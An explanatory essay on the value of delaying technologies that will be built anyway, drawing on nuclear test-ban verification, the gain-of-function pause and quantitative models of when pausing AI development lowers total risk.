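# The value of delaying a technology that will eventually be built anyway

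## What does it mean to delay a technology that will be built anyway?

Delaying a technology means deliberately making it arrive later than it otherwise would. Governments have tried this with embryonic stem-cell research, strong encryption, genetically modified organisms and nuclear weapons, with mixed results, and in 2026 many people want to delay the most advanced AI. Delay differs from relinquishment, which is the attempt to forgo a technology for good, so someone can argue for delay while accepting that the technology is coming.

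Some detailed proposals recommend delaying a technology that will be built anyway, even though this seems to lead to the same outcome later and deprive people of the benefits in the meantime. *AI 2040*, a scenario released by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task) from 2030 to 2040. The group does not think anyone can prevent superintelligence, but, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, it thinks people can slow it until the world is ready.

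Delaying a technology that will be built anyway makes sense as a proposal because its timing, who has it first, what form it takes and what protections are in place by then may all still be open. Nuclear weapons show how much the form can matter. In the 1960s permissive action links, locks that stop unauthorised people from arming a weapon, began to lower the risk of misuse. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, recounts that the military resented the locks, that fitting them lagged for years, and that someone may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Designing the locks in from the start would not have prevented the bomb, but it would have made the bomb harder to misuse.

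### The completion conjecture

The best-known argument that technologies are inevitable comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". If a government cuts funding for one line of research, for example, other fields keep advancing, and in time they either open an indirect route to the same capability or make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

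Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort. Or people might never develop some technology they could have developed, even though other research continued. Someone could also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met, because they expect research to stop before the work is complete. Sandberg adds that in a finite universe there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build, but he calls this an uninteresting complaint. The important question is whether a civilisation could get a capability if some person or small group in it wanted to.

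Technologies are hard to stop in large part because there are so many such groups. Sandberg points to the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of many actors can take a step alone, and each judges its merits with some error, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. If twenty laboratories each have an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will.

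None of this determines when a technology will be built. Sandberg reads the conjecture as denying path dependency (the influence of early choices on later ones) over the whole span of history, but he accepts that it exists over shorter spans. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s. Builders finished most of it in 1991, though the machining of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough. The conjecture is consistent with this wait of more than 160 years, so it leaves a great deal of room for policy to affect timing.

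Scientists who face a funding cut tend to call it futile because someone else will do the work anyway. In *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's summary *Differential technological development*, Bostrom replies that even if a technology is coming, it matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". He also observes that almost nobody calls a funding *increase* futile for the same reason. Researchers' self-interest may explain that, but so may national interest. A technology might bring its inventors a small benefit B and impose a larger harm H on everybody. If H will come whoever builds the technology, even a fairly altruistic country might as well collect B. This reasoning is valid only if H stays the same no matter who builds the technology first or when, and the case for delay rests on denying that it does.

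### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom had drawn the practical conclusion earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He conceded that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because a watertight ban would be extremely difficult in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. His principle of *differential technological development* is therefore to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should be developed before new biological weapons.

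The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if all of them are eventually built. Sandberg argues that there is no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long-range sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) divide the technologies worth speeding up into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the power station that causes the harm. Quantum-safe encryption is a defensive technology because it protects secrets from quantum computers without changing the computers themselves. Solar power is a substitute for burning fuel.

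Delaying dangerous technologies requires predicting which ones will be dangerous, and the record of such predictions is poor, though not hopeless. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Some dangers are easier to foresee. A new long-lived environmental poison is obviously harmful, and physicists could foresee the destructive power of nuclear weapons long before they were built. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable", which seems about right.

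The principle does not always favour delaying a dangerous technology. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help build defences against destructive nanomachines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

### What exactly gets delayed

People who propose delaying a technology may mean delaying when it is researched, built, deployed or spread. Which one they mean matters because each kind of delay lets other activities continue.

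When research is delayed, published results stay available and other researchers often keep working. In 1996 the United States barred federal research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders carried on, several states put up money to keep scientists from moving abroad, and the field continued worldwide. Even a complete halt can come too late. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models the value of scientific research when science may also usher in a period of dangerous technology. With an added danger of 0.132 percent a year, the net return on research is zero if a pause could still postpone that period. If the period has already begun, so that a pause postpones nothing, the return is 251 on the paper's scale, against 331 in a world with no such danger. Results should be similar, according to the paper, where the enabling science is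 already public but nobody has yet turned it into a technology. Most of the case for pausing science at that level of danger therefore depends on pausing before the enabling knowledge becomes public.

Stopping people from *building* something can work even after the knowledge has spread. Sandberg notes that governments failed to keep the general secrets of nuclear weapons but could restrict the raw materials, industrial processes and key components needed to make a bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation used to train a model and check compliance by tracking AI chips. It would also restrict dangerous research but leave existing safe applications in use.

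Work that continues during such a delay can cause problems when the delay ends. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause in AI development, lifting the pause could lead to an explosive advance, which would be riskier than steady progress. The world would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

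Under a delay to deployment, a technology may exist, but people refrain from using it. A 1995 United Nations protocol forbids its parties to use weapons designed to blind people with lasers, and was adopted before any such weapon had reached a battlefield. Work continued on related devices, including weapons that dazzle, and these may partly get around the protocol. For AI, Bostrom distinguishes the time until a system is capable enough from a deliberate pause between then and its general use. He thinks a pause is most valuable at the later point, since researchers can then test the real system instead of guessing at it. However, whoever holds the finished system will be tempted to use it. A deployment delay can also unintentionally slow development. The European Union's restrictions on genetically modified organisms have limited their development as well as their spread, presumably because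 few firms will pay to develop what they cannot sell.

Finally, governments can allow a technology to be used but try to keep it from spreading. The United States tried this in the 1990s with export controls on advanced encryption, and largely failed, because anyone can copy code and send it across a border. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked much better, though Sandberg credits political pressure more than law. This kind of delay protects the lead of the first owners, who remain free to use and improve what they have.

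Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that delays tend to work when the technology needs large, costly and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide on the delay and enforce it. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, small and in demand. He also finds that research and commerce are easier to restrain than the technology itself, because scientists and firms work in the open and have funding and reputations to lose. For example, decades of prohibition drastically cut scientific study of recreational drugs, while illegal producers kept selling them and invented new ones.

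### Step risk and state risk

Whether a delay makes people safer depends on the kind of risk they face. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds. A *state risk* builds up the longer a situation lasts. Asteroids are the standard example, because unless someone learns to deflect them, the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A *step risk* is the one-off risk of making a transition, and the first deployment of very powerful AI is perhaps the clearest case. Waiting adds to a state risk, and it reduces a step risk only if something happens in the meantime to make the step safer.

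A delay often involves both step risk and state risk. Bostrom compares superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once (a step risk), but the disease may kill them on any day they wait (a state risk), and a better surgeon may or may not become available. Bostrom derives a formula for the best time to stop waiting.

The distinction is less clear when the step itself takes a long time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models AI development in which danger accumulates month by month. If the productivity of safety research is only a quarter of the model's fitted value, a rule that caps risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. The rule has to slow development so much that the total risk is higher, even though the risk in each month is lower.

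Other technologies keep advancing while one is delayed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a world that delays superintelligence while advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology, each with its own step risk, continue to develop. The paper argues that one more year of delay might still lower the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous step. It argues against waiting for centuries, because by then humanity would probably have had to take the other steps without AI's help.

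### A small example

Suppose a new means of attack will arrive in year 10 and the defence against it in year 12, leaving people unprotected for two years. Suppose also that each unprotected year carries a 5 percent chance of a disastrous attack, that the defence works perfectly once it exists, and that delaying the means of attack does not delay the defence.

| Delay to the attack | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of disaster |
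|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 9.75% |
| 1 year | Year 11 | Year 12 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 years | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 years | Year 13 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |

The value of a delay is not proportional to its length. If people would be unprotected for two years after a technology arrives, delaying it by one year halves that period, delaying it by two eliminates it, and a third year adds no protection. If the technology also has peaceful uses, the third year still deprives people of those uses.

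Delay helps here only if work on the defence continues while the attack is held back, and that assumption can fail. The same laboratories may be working on both, or the defence may be a vaccine that nobody can design until the pathogen exists. If the defence slips by a year for every year of delay, the gap stays at two years however long the delay. If it slips by six months for every year, closing the gap takes four years instead of two. Bringing the defence forward to year 10 would do as much good as holding the attack back to year 12, without postponing anyone's benefits. Sandberg thinks this side of the principle, speeding up defences, deserves more investigation, partly because researchers are easier to persuade when they are offered new money than when they face cuts.

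### How certain is "certain"?

People who say a technology "will be built anyway" usually mean that it very likely will be, and some delays turn out to be permanent. A 1977 convention banned hostile weather modification when the technology was still limited and unreliable, and militarily useful weather control still does not exist. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and the bans have held, apparently because hardly anyone wants to do it. Some nuclear programmes that were slowed were also never completed.

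A pause meant to be short can also become a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that decision-makers might keep putting off the launch, like a swimmer who balks at cold water, or that their successors might have their own reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. He considers a permanent ban on superintelligence a serious loss because he expects the technology to save a great many lives, whereas few people would say the same of a permanent ban on blinding lasers. Anyone who supports a ten-year delay with, say, a one-in-twenty chance of never ending therefore has to decide how bad it would be to never have the technology.

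## What can be done with the time?

A delay makes a technology safer only if somebody uses the extra time. The main uses are safety research, building institutions, finding ways to verify agreements, and letting firms, courts, schools and the public adapt. Governments could pay for all four without delaying anything, so anyone arguing for delay has to explain why more money would not achieve the same results.

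### Safety research

Money speeds up parallel work, which many people can do at once, much more than serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose that making a technology safe takes 600 person-years of testing, which a team can divide up freely, and five discoveries that must come in order and take two years each. With 60 people on the testing, both parts take ten years. With 600 people, the testing takes one year but the discoveries still take ten. If the technology arrives in year 8, only four of the discoveries will have been made. Delaying it by two years would leave time for the fifth, while hiring more testers would not bring that discovery any sooner.

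Some AI safety researchers defend work that also makes AI more capable by arguing that it advances safety even more. In the example, this can go wrong if their work completes 300 person-years of testing but brings the technology forward from year 10 to year 8. The world would then miss a discovery it needed, in exchange for testing it could have bought.

Real research is harder to divide into tasks that can be done in parallel and tasks that must be done in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI experiments also have what Trammell calls "serial depth". Some computations in a training run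 must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but do not make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also need to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Better tools can relax these limits. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once.

Trammell writes about how fast AI could improve itself, but the same limits apply to research on making AI safe. AI companies hope to use AI to speed up that research. Copies of an AI researcher could do a great deal of parallel work, and faster or more insightful ones could shorten the serial work too. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Demitri Africa argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, while people are still needed to turn vague worries into precise questions and to judge which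 directions matter. Africa predicted in March that this was unlikely to change within 18 months, but AI progress has sped up since then, so it may change sooner.

How long a delay should be depends heavily on how much serial work remains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for this work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. They may be aiming at different levels of risk, but they also seem to disagree about how quickly researchers can solve the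 problem. Trammell suggests getting evidence by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much faster they make progress. Researchers could do this with safety problems.

### Institutions

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, gives some idea of how long it takes to build an international regime. Ireland proposed the first United Nations resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, then spent years looking for a version that everyone could support. The main obstacle, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, was nuclear sharing within NATO, which the United States was considering to reassure its allies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

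The General Assembly unanimously approved a resolution based on the Irish draft on 4 December 1961, but it only called for negotiations. A 1965 resolution set out five principles for a treaty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states then had to ratify it, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970 with 46 parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

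The whole process took more than eleven years. In that time France and China tested their first nuclear weapons, and neither joined the treaty until 1992. A bigger budget for diplomats would probably have made little difference, because governments disagreed about what they wanted.

Governments can reach an agreement in less than eleven years, however, when they are frightened and the agreement requires less of them. The treaty required most of its members to forgo a weapon that five countries would keep. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and they agreed on a partial ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

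AI may leave less time than nuclear weapons did. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost three times as long to negotiate.

### Verification

The 1963 test ban came quickly partly because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. In July and August 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War had met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air, and that underwater sensors would reveal tests in the ocean. The only evidence of a well-buried test would be seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake.

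The experts had data from just one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, and even that data was in dispute. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that the US Atomic Energy Commission first said seismic stations had detected Rainier from no more than 400 km away, then changed the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested.

The Geneva plan called for a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. The network, which was never built, would have identified 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to a five-kiloton explosion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, between 20 and 100 a year, and search 40 to 80 square miles each time.

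New data soon made the problem look harder. The United States carried out seven more underground explosions in October 1958, and five of them produced useful seismic signals. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how American and Soviet scientists met in late 1959 and drew different conclusions from the same explosions. With *M* for seismic magnitude and *Y* for the explosion's yield in kilotons, they fitted these formulas:

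- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, log *Y* is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so a small difference in magnitude makes a large difference in the number of earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000. American physicists also argued that exploding a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If so, the proposed network would miss a bomb with 20 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

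A pause can cut off the data that people need to design a lasting agreement. For example, the nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, so there were no new explosions to help settle the argument.

The two sides also disagreed about access. The United States and Britain wanted intrusive inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted monitoring equipment kept outside its borders, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The 1963 treaty avoided both disputes by banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater but allowing them underground.

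Later agreements covered more as the instruments improved:

| Agreement | Tests it bans | What verification required |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | In the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater | Mostly methods that experts had already accepted in 1958 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed 1974, in force 1990 | Underground, above 150 kilotons | Agreed ways to measure the size of an explosion |
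| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, opened for signature 1996, not yet in force | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network able to detect small underground explosions |

The US Department of Defense raised its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. By 1969, an international group of seismologists judged that explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, though those below one kiloton were still difficult. By the time the 1974 treaty set a limit of 150 kilotons, explosions of that size were therefore easy to detect, but each side also had to trust the other's measurements of their size. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries said in 1976 that they would observe the limit while the treaty awaited ratification. Ratification followed joint experiments in which experts from each country assessed the other's methods, according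 to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The network for a comprehensive ban took even longer. An international group of scientists began designing it in 1976 and ran global trials in 1984, 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. In the first trial, stations mainly sent short summaries of their readings over weather-service channels. By the second, they could send full recordings by satellite. Console writes that the technology of the late 1970s severely limited what the group could test, so more money then would not have been enough. The network now has 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the network, reports that it has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

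Verification research gave governments the option of a test ban they could verify, but better instruments did not remove the political obstacles. Barth found that in 1959 every scientist's position matched their nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. The comprehensive treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

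For AI, much of this work remains. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The test-ban treaties suggest that governments can begin with the activities they already know how to check, before they have a complete set of tools.

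### Adaptation

Firms, courts, schools and the public adapt largely by trial and error. When electric motors became available, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large motor. The biggest gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around a separate motor for each machine. Courts usually have to wait until someone suffers a new kind of harm and sues, and appeals can take years more. A school that changes its exams because pupils use AI will not know how well the change worked until a class has taken the new exams. Money can pay for more judges and teachers, but they would still have to wait for cases to arise and for pupils to sit the exams.

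Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated sooner with futures in which this happens later. In the later futures, governments, companies and individuals will have had longer to get used to AI, and will probably be better at adopting more advanced systems. However, some dangers will also have had longer to grow, including AI-generated propaganda and the threat of biological attacks.

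People can only adapt to technology they encounter. Delaying the most advanced AI models therefore helps with adaptation if people can keep using the current ones, while a ban on all AI models would help much less. Adaptation is also a weaker reason for a pause than the other three, at least if the pause is supposed to end, because it is hard to say when a society has finished adapting.

### What makes bought time idle?

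Extra time is likely to be wasted unless there is a plan for what to do with it, people available to do that work, and a stated condition for ending the delay. Amodei thinks a pause on AI in 2023 would have failed the first requirement, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

The United States' 2014 to 2017 pause on gain-of-function research passed all three but still had disappointing results. This research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. It can help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, but an altered virus might escape from a laboratory, or someone might misuse the method.

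In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, counted 21 halted projects and later exempted ten of them.

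The pause was meant to allow time for a review of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, followed by a new policy, and it would end once that policy was adopted. A federal biosecurity advisory board led the review, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk-benefit analysis, and the National Academies held public meetings. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of the research was risky enough to need additional oversight. In December 2017 the health department adopted a policy under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals before they received funding, and NIH lifted the pause.

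Under the new policy, the panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, and in 2023 the advisory board recommended covering more research. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month President Trump ordered a replacement. The White House said in a fact sheet, quoted in AllSides' *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research* (2025), that policies over several decades had "lacked adequate enforcement, transparency, and top-down oversight".

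The replacement, released in July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires independent assessments of some other projects (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). It is also based on the possible consequences of research, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

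The White House's criticism is partly political, since Trump's supporters often blame this kind of research for COVID-19, a claim that remains disputed. But the Biden administration had also decided to replace the 2017 policy that came out of the pause, so administrations from both parties thought it was inadequate. This does not show that the pause did harm, or that a review without a pause would have gone better.

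The weak point was that the government could end the pause by adopting a policy, whether or not the policy made research safer. The order of May 2025 had a similar weakness. It suspended dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write one. They missed the deadline by almost eleven months. According to Reason (2025), Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, saw no practical reason for the White House to be late.

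A better condition for ending the pause would have been based on the danger itself. Gryphon's analysts had found that data on accidents and human error in laboratories were scarce. The government could have asked laboratories to collect those data during the pause, and let each type of experiment resume once its estimated risk was below a stated level. Biologists did something closer to this in the 1970s, when they resumed recombinant DNA experiments under containment rules that depended on the risk. A stricter condition might take much longer to meet, or be impossible to meet, and the pause could then become permanent by accident. This would be less likely if the government had to either publicly renew the pause by a set date or let it lapse.

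## When does waiting lower the total risk?

Waiting lowers the total risk if it reduces the risk of the eventual transition by more than it adds during the delay. This comparison leaves out what people lose by getting the technology later, including any lives it would have saved during that time.

### The basic rule

Suppose people could deploy a dangerous new technology whenever they liked. Deploying it after *t* years carries a step risk *P*(*t*), which falls as safety research continues. Until then, wars, engineered pandemics and other dangers add up to a background hazard of *h* per year, which a successful transition would end. People have to survive both the wait and the transition, and their chance of doing so is

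exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))

Each further year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion *h*, and raises the second by the proportional gain in the chance of a safe transition. People should therefore keep waiting while

−*P*′(*t*) / (1 − *P*(*t*)) > *h*

where −*P*′(*t*) is the speed at which the step risk is falling. If another year would raise the chance of a safe transition from 80 to 82 percent, for example, the proportional gain is 2.5 percent. That year is worth waiting unless the background hazard is above about 2.5 percent.

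Now suppose the step risk starts at 20 percent and halves every five years, which is a continuous rate of decline *k* of 0.139 (ln 2 divided by 5) per year. The time to go ahead is when the two sides of the rule are equal, which happens at *P* = *h* / (*k* + *h*). Going ahead immediately would give an 80 percent chance of survival.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Step risk by then | Overall chance of survival |
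|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24 years | 0.7% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 19 years | 1.4% | 95% |
| 1% | 8 years | 6.7% | 86% |
| 2% | 3 years | 12.6% | 82% |
| Above about 3.5% | None | 20% | 80% |

With a background hazard of 0.2 percent a year, the 19-year wait accounts for most of the remaining risk, about 3.7 percentage points against 1.4 for the transition. Waiting still lowers the total risk, because the early years reduce the transition risk by much more than the background risk they add. By year 19, another year would reduce the transition risk by only 0.2 points, no more than the background hazard for that year.

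Nobody knows the background hazard. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. For human-caused dangers, they use the economist Nicholas Stern's often-cited figure of 0.1 percent a year. If natural disasters were the only background danger, the best wait in the example would be about 73 years.

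Only dangers that the technology would remove count towards *h*. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year but the technology would remove only a fifth of it, people face the other 0.8 percent whether they wait or not, and the best wait increases from eight years to 19.

The rule can also favour deploying something that is still very dangerous. If the step risk will stay at 50 percent and the background hazard will never fall, waiting only adds to the total risk, since a constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. But if safety research has stalled only temporarily and researchers are likely to make a breakthrough in ten years, it may be best to wait for it, even though next year will bring no improvement.

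Decision-makers who face different risks will prefer different dates. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would want to deploy the technology after eight years. If the risk to humanity as a whole is only 0.2 percent a year, deploying it then would reduce humanity's chance of survival from 95 to 92 percent.

### How fast does safety improve?

Very slow and very fast safety progress both shorten the best wait. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the transition's risk too little to offset the background hazard. If it is very fast, the transition soon becomes so safe that waiting longer would reduce its risk only slightly. The following table keeps the initial step risk at 20 percent and the background hazard at 0.2 percent a year.

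| Time for the step risk to halve | Best wait | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | 98.5% |
| 5 years | 19 years | 95% |
| 30 years | 40 years | 85% |
| 50 years | 33 years | 82% |
| 80 years | 7 years | 80% |
| More than 87 years | None | 80% |

The longest waits are not the most valuable. When the step risk halves every 50 years, people would wait 33 years to lower the total risk by less than two percentage points. They might well decide the reduction was not worth what they gave up in the meantime.

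*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* roughly estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and assumes that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, the paper favours delay as long as each year of waiting adds less than about one percentage point to other existential risks.

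The basic rule favours delay more at first, when the chance of success is 50 percent. A gain of one percentage point is then a relative increase of 2 percent, so waiting would lower the total risk with a background hazard of up to 2 percent. The hazard can exceed the one-point gain because a catastrophe during the wait only changes the outcome if the transition would have gone well.

But the assumption of steady progress is doubtful. It implies that researchers would need 25 years to cut the risk from 50 to 25 percent, but only one year to cut it from 2 to 1 percent. If progress slows as researchers run out of easy problems, the risk may never reach zero, and people will have to decide how much of it to accept.

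### A pause during AI development

AI companies do not take one big step. They release a series of models, each of which may be dangerous to develop and to use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adapts the basic rule to this case. One more month of pause lowers the total risk if

*mA* > *w*

Here *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard from keeping the current model in use for another month. The left side is still the gain in safety from waiting, and *w* replaces *h*. The main difference is that the danger during the wait now comes from AI itself.

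The paper's example covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. The paper uses cumulative hazard *H* because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added. A cumulative hazard of *H* corresponds to a probability of 1 − exp(−*H*), so a 75 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

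Now the company pauses for 12 months at the start and continues its safety research. Each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, so after a year 35.6 percent remains, or 0.493. Keeping the first model in use during the pause adds 0.018. The total hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

The 75 and 40 percent figures are both inputs based on the AI Futures Project's own judgments, so they aren't evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk by that much. The 40 percent was the project's estimate for a system in which outside assessors measure each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper treats that system as a 12-month pause, then sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk to 40 percent.

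The example shows that a pause can remove much more risk than it adds. The first month removes about 0.119 of cumulative hazard and adds only 0.002. That month would still be worthwhile if safety research were about fifty times less productive. A background hazard of 1 percent a year from other causes would make little difference, since it would add less than 0.001 a month.

This advantage disappears late in development. In the example, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when models are most capable. After about month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research raises the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and new research has little hazard left to reduce. Keeping the final model in use at the end would carry roughly a 45 percent chance of catastrophe per month. The paper's cap on monthly risk can therefore increase the total risk when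 safety research is weak, because it mostly slows development near the end, when delay is very dangerous.

Several assumptions make the early pause look good:

- What researchers learn from the first model protects people just as well from later ones.
- The danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, for instance because AI that is still under control helps to align its successors.
- Computing power stands still during the pause, so unused capacity cannot build up and make later progress faster.
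- The company obeys the rules, and rivals matter only by limiting how long it can wait.

If half of what researchers learn becomes obsolete over the period, and stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9. But waiting until then lowers the risk only modestly more than pausing immediately. In this scenario, the company also moves its other research computing into safety, and the risk falls from 75 to 27 percent with a pause in month 9, compared with 30 percent with an immediate pause.

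Many people think the initial risk is much lower than 75 percent. The paper mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. Scaling down all the hazards in the example reduces the risk a pause removes and the risk it adds in the same proportion, so an early pause would still lower the total risk, but by fewer percentage points.

### The argument for moving faster

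In the models so far, safety improves with time. Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner consider a world in which it depends on technology instead. Each level of technology *A* has its own hazard rate δ(*A*). Some advances raise it, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and others lower it, such as better vaccines. If technology advances at speed *v*(*A*), the total hazard is

∫ δ(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*

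People pass through the same stages of technology at any speed, but they spend less time in each one if they move faster. Suppose technology has to go through three stages before it becomes safe, with hazards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent a year. If each stage lasts 20 years, the hazards add up to 0.14 and the chance of surviving all three is 87 percent. If each lasts ten years, the total is 0.07 and the chance is 93 percent. People living through the faster version might reasonably feel that things were getting worse, since they would reach the most dangerous stage ten years earlier.

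Speeding up helps in this way only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, and a temporary burst of progress does not change that. Stopping progress permanently would not prevent a catastrophe either, because any constant hazard rate above zero eventually leads to one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

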